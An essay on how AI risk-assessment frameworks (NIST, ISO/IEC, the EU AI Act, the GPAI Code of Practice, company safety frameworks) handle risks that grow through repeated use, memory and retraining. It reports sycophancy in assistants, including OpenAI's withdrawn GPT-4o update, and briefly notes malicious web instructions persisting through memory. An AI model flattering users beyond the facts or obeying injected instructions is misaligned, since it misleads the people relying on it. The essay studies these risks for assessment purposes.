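# Adapting AI risk assessment frameworks to systems whose risks evolve through repeated interaction

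## What risk assessment is, and how repeated use can change a risk

Risk assessment means working out what harm a product or activity could do, how likely that harm is and how serious it would be. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence usually do this with a framework, a general method that a standards body or legislature has written for many organisations to follow. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards published by the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the European Union's AI Act. AI systems are harder to assess than a product such as a kettle, which changes little with use, because both the system and its user can change over repeated interactions. By the thousandth conversation, an AI assistant may have stored a lot of information about its user, its provider may have retrained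 it, and the user may have handed over to it tasks she used to do herself.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity

Risk assessment is simplest in workplace safety. *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance for employers from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), begins with hazards, which are anything that may cause harm, such as a solvent, an unguarded machine or a bad way of lifting boxes. For each hazard, the employer decides how likely it is that someone gets hurt and how badly, then removes the hazard or puts controls in place. The employer writes down the findings and reviews the controls when staff, processes or equipment change. Employers must do what is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, but HSE does not expect them to eliminate all risk.

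The AI frameworks keep this basic definition. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of its framework, has nearly the same definition but refers to the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. That wording suits a harm that occurs at a specific time better than one that builds up over months.

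ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from which NIST adapted some of its terms, splits risk assessment into identification (what could go wrong), analysis (how likely and how bad it is) and evaluation (whether that is acceptable). Assessment is one part of risk management, and is followed by treatment, then monitoring and review. In treatment, the organisation changes the design, adds a safeguard or drops the product. Any risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk.

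Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. One hazard is that it gives a wrong dose, which could kill a patient. Testers find a wrong dose in one of every 10,000 answers. The hospital adds a filter that passes dosing questions to a pharmacist and catches nine in ten errors, so the residual risk is one wrong dose per 100,000 answers, with the same severity. Staff then check the logs every month to see whether the filter still catches nine in ten errors.

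This arithmetic assumes that test results still hold after release, which they may not. NIST warns that some risks are latent at one stage and may increase "as AI systems adapt and evolve", and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. EU legislators included the possibility of change in their definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says that tests before deployment often fail to predict how systems behave in the real world.

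### Five routes from use to risk

The simplest way repeated use can change a risk is by increasing exposure. Someone who asks an assistant eight questions a day gets 2,920 answers in a year. If each answer carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such answer is $1-(1-0.0001)^{2920}$, or about 25%. This cumulative risk grows with use even though the risk per answer stays the same. Exposure can also build up without any error. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that details a person shares for separate tasks can become more revealing in combination.

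What a system stores from one session can change its answers in the next. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave language models different kinds of material drawn from them. They tested for sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. User profiles like those a memory feature builds were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

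A provider can also update the model itself from usage data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened an existing reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a small trial with users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

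Updates of this kind can be very frequent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, turns users' reactions into training signals for its model Composer and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor runs its tests on each version before release, so it can repeat its assessment several times a day.

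Repeated use can change the person even when the system stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they started using it. If a hospital relies on those clinicians to catch what the software misses, its residual risk has risen even though the software hasn't changed. Users' beliefs and their reliance on a system can shift in the same way.

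Finally, repeated use can change a risk by changing the data and institutions around the system. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs alter its own later inputs or training data. For example, a lender might screen applicants with an AI tool that underrates people from one district. The lender rejects those applicants and never learns which would have repaid, so next year's data contain only the loans the tool recommended. Retraining on that data would entrench the mistake, but the harm does not depend on retraining. Li and colleagues note that repeated reliance on similar recommendations may reinforce a bias across many decisions, and loan officers who have seen the same advice for a year may start to treat it as policy.

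Li and colleagues use the term "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of interactions, even when no single event is clearly harmful. Their term "trajectory" covers the whole sequence of interactions and the changes in the system and in the people or institutions that use it. The routes can reinforce one another, so the 25% figure above, which treats answers as independent, is too simple. For example, memory can carry one mistaken assumption into the next hundred answers.

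### Context, memory and weights

People often say that an assistant "learns" from its users, which can refer to three different processes. A language model computes each answer from its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and its context, the text it is given for that answer. Its behaviour can change because of the context alone, because software adds stored information to the context, or because the weights change.

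An AI system can adapt within a conversation using only the context. If a user mentions at the start that she is vegetarian, the system will suggest recipes without meat, but only until the conversation ends. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that this kind of reasoning is not continual learning, because it leaves no lasting change in the system.

Persistent memory is information that a system stores in one session and uses in later ones. The software around the model writes notes, keeps them outside the model and inserts the relevant ones into new conversations. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses that each session still begins from the same frozen weights. External storage offers some reassurance, because people can inspect the notes and reverse them, but the system's behaviour can still change while the weights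 stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test on simulated banking tasks in which an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) kept its memory between attempts at the same task. After a failure, the researchers gave it the correct resolution. With one of the models, these corrections raised the average success rate from about 25% to about 40%, without any change to the weights.

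Stored memories can make a system more sycophantic. In a control experiment for *PersistBench* (2026), five models answered 200 queries with the user's memories and then without them. Sycophantic answers fell substantially when the memories were absent, though an average of roughly 30% remained. Some of that remainder may be a scoring error, because the model that judged the answers was given the memories in both conditions and could mark a reply as pandering to a belief that the answering model had not received. Memory can also create a security problem. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page would normally last for one session, but a system that writes untrusted text straight into memory can carry it into later ones.

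Continual learning, in its strict sense, means updating a model's parameters after deployment using new data. (*Learning on the Job* also uses the term for changes to memory.) Such an update affects everyone who uses the new version, and it can make the model lose abilities it had before. Each update also requires new evaluation and safety testing, which *Learning on the Job* gives as one reason weight updates are infrequent in most agents. New weights give assessors an obvious time to test again, whereas an agent's memory of a user changes during ordinary use and nobody repeats the tests.

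| Process | Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting in context | The text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends | One user, in one conversation |
| Retrieving from memory | Notes stored outside the model | Until someone deletes them or the system revises them | Usually one user or one team |
| Updating the weights | The model's parameters | Until the next update or a rollback | Everyone who uses that version |

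Real products combine all three channels. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, while a separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use a personal account's chats to improve its models. One message can therefore influence the rest of a conversation, be recalled months later as a memory, and be used as training data. Researchers are also trying to make the channels work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation through context with adaptation through weights and argues for studying them jointly.

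### One person, one assistant, one year

Suppose an office manager consults a general assistant with memory every day for a year about her work, her health and the people in her life. Such products are ordinary by late 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that its assistant, Claude, has memory on by default for consumer accounts and saves topics during a chat so that it can draw on them in the next one. Claude leaves out health and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in. Suppose the office manager's assistant works in much the same way, and she has opted in because she was tired of having to explain her migraines repeatedly.

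In January she asks the assistant how to word a complaint to a colleague, whether poor sleep can bring on a migraine, and what her sister's silence after a quarrel might mean. The assistant gives sensible answers. It drafts a polite email, tells her that poor sleep is a common trigger and that she should see a doctor if the headaches get worse, and suggests a few possible reasons for the silence.

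By the summer, the assistant's memory holds notes that the colleague undermines her, that she prefers to manage her health without doctors and that her sister is unreliable. She typed these things on bad days, and the assistant bases later answers on them. The provider has also replaced the model twice, training each version partly on ratings from users like her. The assistant now searches company folders for background, and those folders include reports she drafted with it. By December, she has not seen a doctor or phoned her sister since the spring, and she takes most decisions to the assistant before she talks to anybody else.

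A reviewer who read any one of the 2,900 answers on its own would probably approve it. Li and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which an assistant keeps validating one account of a conflict across sessions, while each reply acknowledges the user's distress and contains nothing prohibited. They present this as a scenario to investigate, not a finding, and the office manager example is also hypothetical.

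Repeated use could also have helped her, since people learn most things through repetition. She might have learned to write difficult emails on her own, kept a headache diary at the assistant's suggestion and taken it to a doctor, and rehearsed the call to her sister before making it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that specialist chatbots can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression, and a patient who improved this way would also have changed through repeated use. To call a change a harm, an assessor has to name the adverse outcome and ask what would have happened without the assistant, because the sisters might have stopped speaking anyway.

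Before release, the assessor can test the assistant only with an empty memory and on a model that the provider will replace within months, and cannot observe how the office manager will use it. Can a method designed for assessing systems before release rate the risk in this case?

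## How the main frameworks classify and score risk

An assessor rating the office manager's assistant first has to decide whether to rate the language model, the product built around it, the purpose for which the provider sells the product, or the effects on the office manager. The main frameworks differ on what to rate, and most leave the assessor to decide how to calculate the score.

### NIST and ISO leave the scale open

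NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents the AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and sector. The framework has four core functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risk and sets its policies (Govern), works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect (Map), analyses and tracks the risks it has found (Measure), and ranks them and decides how to respond (Manage). Govern covers everything the organisation does with AI, while the other three can apply to one system at one stage of its life. The hospital with the medicines chatbot would name someone with the power to withdraw it (Govern), identify wrong doses as a danger to patients (Map), find the rate of one in 10,000 (Measure) and add the pharmacist's filter (Manage).

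NIST gives no fixed scale for likelihood or magnitude and sets no risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Organisations take their tolerance from the law or the norms of their sector, and define a reasonable one themselves where neither provides it. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework and rate the same chatbot differently. However, NIST says that if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

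NIST acknowledges two difficulties in measuring risk, and both are especially awkward for slow harms. The first is that a poorly understood risk is hard to measure, and the lack of a measurement doesn't show that the risk is either high or low. The second is that assessing a system that replaces or supports human activity requires a human baseline, which NIST considers hard to systematise. For the office manager, the baseline might be advice from friends, or a year without any advice.

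NIST adds detail through profiles, documents that apply the general framework to one kind of system or sector. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile most relevant to chatbots is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which lists twelve risks:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
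- confabulation (false output stated with confidence)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

The office manager's case fits the category "Human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance, emotional entanglement, automation bias (trusting a machine's output over other evidence) and unjustified aversion to using the machine. The profile notes that some risks appear abruptly and others over a long period, and it suggests actions for each of the twelve risk categories. But it doesn't score them, so an assessor who had put the case in the right category would still have to decide how to score a year of conversations.

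NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions don't affect how an organisation scores a risk.

The ISO/IEC standards have a similar gap. ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 were both published in 2023. The first is guidance that adapts ISO's general risk management process to AI. The second sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation chooses its own risk criteria, estimates likelihood and consequences, selects controls and explains any omissions from the standard's list of controls. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against the standard, but customers can take the certificate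 only as evidence of a working process, not as evidence that a given chatbot is safe.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessment, which covers how a system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. This shifts attention from the organisation to the people outside it. The assistant's provider might list "bad publicity over health advice" in its risk register, but an impact assessment should list the missed doctor's appointment and perhaps the estrangement from the sister.

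Organisations that want a number often use a risk matrix. In the common five-by-five version, the assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings. A score of 4 might require only a note in the file, while a score of 20 might block a release. The method is quick, and people without statistical training can use it. But the score depends on whether likelihood is estimated per conversation, per user or per year.

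### The EU AI Act sorts systems by intended purpose

The EU AI Act has four risk tiers, shown as a pyramid in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties (chatbots, for example, must usually disclose that they are machines), and a large, unregulated base of minimal-risk systems. Providers don't normally calculate probability or severity to find their tier, because legislators weighed the risks in advance for whole classes of use.

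The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the EU AI Act's high-risk tier. The first covers AI that is a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent check before sale, as some medical devices do. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness.

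A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as being intended for a narrow procedural task or to improve work that a person has already completed. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. All four conditions refer to what the provider intends. For example, a bank might buy a tool to tidy up credit assessments that its loan officers have already written. After a year, the officers may be writing two careless lines and leaving the rest to the tool. The tool's intended purpose would be the same, but most of the human judgment that justified the exemption would be gone.

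General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their providers sell them for almost any use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

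On this reading, the office manager's assistant could well be high-risk, but only because somebody might use it to screen job applicants. Annex III doesn't list a year of conversations about migraines and a sister as a high-risk use, and the number of conversations doesn't affect the tier. The tier can change if someone modifies the system's intended purpose, or if the Commission, which must review the list every year, adds a use to it.

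Classifying systems by purpose lets a provider determine a product's risk tier before anyone uses it, and lets an authority check that tier from documents. Providers of high-risk systems must also run a risk management process, monitor the system after release and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, though the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

Most of these duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for Annex III uses, due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons legislators gave were that the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late.

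The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems on the market before a cut-off date. Their providers may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as its design stays the same, and the full rules apply once the design changes significantly. This test works well for a machine that doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but an assistant that stores notes about its user can behave quite differently after a year even if its design hasn't changed. The recital on the grace period doesn't address that case.

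The amendment recognises in one place that systems can shape their own future data. It allows providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The lender's feedback loop in the previous section is an example. The provision does not require them to look for such bias.

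The missing standards matter because they would turn the Act's general duties into methods. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one referenced in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The European Parliament counted one published standard by October 2026, on quality management, with the rest still in development. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that in late November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work. For now, providers have no harmonised standard for estimating risk as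 the Act defines it.

### The Code of Practice and company frameworks look at capability

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as chatbots. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess systemic risk, the large-scale risk that comes with the most powerful capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, offers these providers a way to comply. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold.

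Every signatory's list includes four systemic risks. Three are loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It is the closest of the four to a risk that grows with use, and the text mentions "multi-turn interactions" as a particular concern. The office manager's case still wouldn't fit easily, because nobody is targeting her and her assistant, which agrees with her a little too often, has no strategy.

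Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, and public mental health is among the examples they have to consider. A slow harm to public mental health could qualify, but only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may not be, since a companion app can run on a cheap older model. The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, including speed, wide reach, a tendency to set off other risks, and harm that is difficult to reverse. Slow onset isn't on the list, though some slow harms are hard to reverse.

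Scoring takes two steps. A signatory first estimates the probability and severity of each risk, and may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a matrix, or a numerical range. It then compares the model with its own risk tiers. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one level that the model hasn't reached. For example, a company might set one tier at "can find known software flaws" and the next at "can break into a well-defended network unaided". Signatories add a safety margin in case their tests have underestimated the model, its abilities improve later, or the safeguards fail. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, notes that companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so beforehand, which stops them from relaxing the limit when a release is due.

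Signatories account for time in this procedure by estimating when they will have a model that passes the next tier. This estimate forecasts the progress of their research, not how a risk grows as one user keeps using a model. The Code also lets a signatory skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. That comparison relies heavily on capability benchmarks, which won't distinguish between two models with equal scores even if one of them will run in a product with a long memory. Under the Code, signatories should also consider the software into which a model may be built, as far as they can foresee it, so a careful assessor could raise the difference in memory there.

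Many of these ideas came from AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first appeared in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable documents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and set two thresholds for each. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

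That version also gave five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and its harm had to be either instantaneous or irremediable. The last criterion excludes most risks that evolve through repeated interaction, because a gradual harm that people can recover from would fail it. OpenAI's reason was that a company needs to prepare in advance for a harm that leaves no time to react, but can respond to a slower one as evidence comes in. Responding to slower harms this way works only if someone is collecting the evidence.

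Google DeepMind went somewhat further in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions, in high-stakes settings and at severe scale. The policy therefore accounts for influence that builds up, but the model's capability still triggers the safeguards.

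This focus on capability makes sense for catastrophic misuse. One successful attack with a biological weapon would be a disaster, so a developer needs to know whether the model can help at all. Measuring capability is much less useful for the office manager's problem, because a model needs no exceptional ability to agree with someone every day for a year.

### What a "post-deployment" label records

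Some tools classify risks without scoring them. The best known is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in 2024. They extracted 777 risks from 43 existing lists and sorted them by subject and by cause. The subject classification has seven domains, such as privacy, misinformation and human-computer interaction. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these three distinctions also has a category for risks that don't fit or whose source was unclear.

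Almost two thirds of the risks in the first version had the label "post-deployment" in the timing column. The label means only that a risk occurs after release, so this share doesn't show that researchers had paid close attention to risks that develop with use. The label applies both to a chatbot that recommends a lethal dose to a patient in its first answer and to the loss of skill among clinicians who have worked with AI for three months, although only the loss of skill requires months of repeated use.

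The label can also separate a harm from its origin. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, had causes in training and effects after release, but a single entry for "sycophancy" has to be classified as before release, after it, or in the leftover category. The catalogue is meant to give researchers a common vocabulary, and these limits are not faults for that purpose. But identifying accumulative risks would require more columns, such as whether the harm depends on earlier interactions and whether it fades when people stop using the system.

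| Framework | What it rates | When | Who does the rating | Does length of use enter the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Risks of a system in its context | Throughout the system's life | The organisation that builds or uses it | Only if the organisation includes it |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | Risks from an organisation's AI | At intervals and when things change | The organisation; auditors can certify its process under 42001 | Only if the organisation's own criteria include it |
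| ISO/IEC 42005 | Effects on people and society | At stages the organisation chooses | The organisation | No fixed score |
| EU AI Act, choice of tier | Intended purpose | Before release | Legislators set the tiers; the provider applies them | No |
| GPAI Code of Practice | Systemic risks of a model | Before release, with lighter checks during its life | The provider, usually with outside evaluators | Not required; the forecast is of future capability |
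| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities of a model | Mainly before release | The developer | Generally no |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Nothing; it sorts risks | Not applicable | Researchers | No; it records only before or after deployment |

### One harm, three scores

Suppose that each conversation with an assistant has a 0.0001 chance of leading to some serious harm, such as a user giving up a medicine she needs. If the conversations are independent and the chance never changes, the formula from the previous section puts the probability of at least one such harm in 1,000 conversations at

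$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%.

Now suppose that the chance grows by 0.5% with each conversation, perhaps because the assistant's memory fills with the user's own mistaken beliefs. This is relative growth, so the second conversation has a chance of 0.0001005, and conversation number $k$ has a chance of $0.0001\times1.005^{k-1}$. To find the probability of at least one harm, multiply together the chances that each conversation passes safely and subtract the result from one:

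$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.0001\times1.005^{k-1}\right)\approx 0.946.$$

The answer is about 95%. By the thousandth conversation, the chance of harm per conversation is nearly 1.5%, about 146 times its starting value. The growth rate is invented, and a real one could equally be negative, for example if the user learns to check what the assistant tells her.

An assessor needs probability bands to put these figures into a five-by-five matrix. A typical set might be rare (1) for probabilities below 1%, unlikely (2) for 1–10%, possible (3) for 10–50%, likely (4) for 50–90% and almost certain (5) for anything higher. This example uses a severity of 4 out of 5.

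| Chance of harm per conversation | After 100 conversations | After 500 | After 1,000 | Likelihood grade at 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5% each time | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2 | 8 |
| Stays the same | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 2 | 8 |
| Grows by 0.5% each time | 1.3% | 19.9% | 94.6% | 5 | 20 |

An assessor who rates a single conversation gets yet another score, 4, because a chance of 0.0001 is "rare". The same assistant can therefore score 4, 8 or 20 without any arithmetical error. The matrix is also coarse. It gives the falling and the constant risk the same score, although one is almost five times the other. If the constant risk ran for another 54 conversations, it would cross the 10% line and its score would rise from 8 to 12.

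Assessors can easily fix part of this problem by stating the exposure, as in "unlikely over 1,000 conversations", so that others can check the claim. Justifying the assumption that the chance of harm stays constant is much harder, because the three cases look so similar early on. If 1,000 people each had 100 conversations in a trial, the assessor should expect about 10 people to be harmed if the risk is constant and about 13 if it is growing, a gap that luck could easily produce. If each tester instead had only one conversation, with a system whose memory was empty, the constant and growing risks would give the same result on average, however many testers took part.

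The 9.5% figure also wrongly treats all users alike. Suppose instead that 99 users in 100 face no risk, and the remaining one faces a 1% chance of harm in every conversation. The average risk per conversation is still 0.0001, but over 1,000 conversations almost every vulnerable user is harmed, which amounts to about 1% of all users. A score based on the average would overstate how many people are harmed and would not show who they are.

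Some harms develop gradually, as when a clinician slowly becomes worse at spotting tumours, so there is no obvious event whose probability an assessor could estimate. The assessor can instead define a threshold, such as "detects at least 5% fewer tumours without AI after six months", and estimate how many clinicians will cross it. The matrix can use that figure like any other, and both NIST and ISO allow this approach. However, they leave the period and the threshold to the organisation, which may never have thought to choose either.

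## The view that existing frameworks already cover changing risk

On one view, the frameworks already expect organisations to watch for change, so organisations should just choose a period and a threshold. On this view, NIST and the EU's legislators knew that AI systems and their users change after release, and wrote continuing duties to deal with it. If slow harms still go unnoticed, it is because organisations don't carry out those duties thoroughly enough. They should apply the frameworks fully, and experts should write a profile for any kind of product for which the general text is too vague.

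Using existing frameworks has practical advantages. A new framework would need its own definitions, technical standards and trained auditors, and the European standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the AI Act alone. Evidence about slow harms is still coming in, and a voluntary profile is much easier to correct than a statute. Companies that favour flexible guidance add that a credit model, a coding agent and a companion chatbot change in different ways, so one mandatory list of checks would fit some of them badly. This argument may still be right even though flexible guidance gives those companies less to comply with.

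### NIST's clauses on systems in use

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each of its four functions into numbered outcomes called subcategories, several of which concern the period after release. Under Measure 2.4, an organisation monitors how a system behaves in production, and under Measure 3.1 it regularly looks for "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" in light of the system's actual performance. The monitoring plan in Manage 4.1 covers how users give feedback, appeal or override the system, and how staff respond to incidents, handle changes and retire the system. Under Manage 2.4, named people need the means to disengage or deactivate a system whose results no longer match its intended use.

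The Playbook, NIST's companion guide of suggested actions, is more specific about risks that change after release. Its *Measure* page describes "drift", in which a changing environment leaves a system outside the assumptions of its original design. It recommends that organisations compare production figures with the same figures from before release, and consider "feedback loop risks" when the two differ. For risks that emerge over time or are hard to measure, it suggests that organisations name someone to track them, use methods such as user research, and record a rate and severity before approving the next version. Its advice on managing risk also includes scheduled red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and sharing information about near misses.

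It is less clear whether such monitoring would detect a harm that develops slowly. Suppose that an assistant with an empty memory agrees too readily in 10% of its answers, and that each month of stored memories adds one percentage point. Users leave after a year and new ones replace them, so the provider always has equal numbers at each stage. The average across all users is then 15.5% every month. A provider that follows the Playbook would see that this is worse than the 10% it measured before release. But the gap never widens, so it looks like an ordinary difference between testers and real customers. The average also hides the 21% rate among users in their twelfth month.

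The provider could fix this by breaking the figure down by length of use. The Playbook already recommends separate results for groups defined by age, gender or region, and favours measurements that look for pockets of failure over ones that average across test cases. The case for applying the framework more fully is most persuasive here, because the change would add only one column to a spreadsheet and follows from NIST's own advice. But nothing in NIST's text would lead a provider to break results down this way, and a provider that never did could still truthfully report that it monitors for emergent risks.

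Even organisations that adopt NIST's voluntary framework may select only the subcategories that suit their resources. A defender can reply that making guidance compulsory is a job for legislators, and that a small clinic and a company with a billion users shouldn't have to do the same things. Still, a provider can decline advice to apply the framework fully. The practice of monitoring deployed AI is also immature. NIST (2026) described its best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent".

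### The EU AI Act's cycle of assessment and monitoring

The AI Act turns similar ideas into legal duties, at least for high-risk systems. Article 9 obliges providers to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's lifecycle, with regular review. The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists four steps in paragraph 2:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose
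- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse
- (c) evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from monitoring after release
- (d) adopt measures to address the risks identified under point (a)

The data for point (c) come from the monitoring system that Article 72 requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on an AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. They must follow a written plan and, where relevant, study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

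The lender's tool that underrates applicants from one district shows how the cycle should work. If the provider's monitoring shows after eight months that approvals there are falling steadily, the provider evaluates the new risk under point (c). The lender has no repayment records for people it rejected, so the provider could ask it to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the tool would narrowly reject and see how many repay. If they repay as often as everyone else, the provider would correct the tool and monitor it for the next eight months.

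Point (d) poses a difficulty because it requires measures only for the risks identified under point (a). On a literal reading, a provider would have to evaluate a risk revealed by its monitoring but would not have to address it. Defenders can reasonably reply that the process is "iterative", so a risk revealed by monitoring counts as a known risk under point (a) in the next round, and the duty to act then applies. Article 9(5) also supports them. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, and to bring the overall residual risk to an acceptable level.

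The reply that the process is iterative doesn't help with misuse, because point (a) covers only use for the intended purpose. If the bank's loan officers leave most of their thinking to the tidying-up tool, and that counts as misuse, the risk enters the cycle under point (b) and can never move to point (a), however well known it becomes. The provider's duty to act then rests on Article 9(5) alone. That is probably enough, since it would make little sense for the law to have providers estimate the risks of misuse and then ignore them.

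Article 9(3) is a more serious limit because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. For the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours after three months with AI, the obvious remedy is regular practice without the software, which only the hospital can arrange. A defender would answer that the provider can recommend such practice in its instructions, offer training (which Article 9(5) mentions), and build an unaided mode into the product. Most slow harms that people have described have some design remedy of this kind, so the limit excludes less than it first appears to.

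Article 9's limit is harder to defend for a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce. On a literal reading, Article 9 doesn't cover such a risk at all, so the risk is also left out of the residual risk, which is supposed to include whatever remains after every feasible measure. Legislators can hardly have intended that. But a provider would have an argument for leaving a slow and poorly understood harm out of the file, and harms that develop through repeated interaction are often of that kind.

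The testing rules also focus mainly on the period before release. Providers must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 60 also lets them test it in real-world conditions for six months, with a possible extension of six more. In principle, a provider could observe a year of use before release and set a threshold for month twelve, but it would probably have replaced the model by then.

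The defenders also have the better of the argument on another objection, that Article 72 concerns the performance of systems and doesn't mention changes in the people who use them. The monitoring is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which go well beyond accuracy. Article 9 requires that the risk to people be kept acceptable, and Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on a system. A provider can't tell whether oversight still works at the bank without finding out how often the loan officers overrule the tool, and whether they did so more often a year ago.

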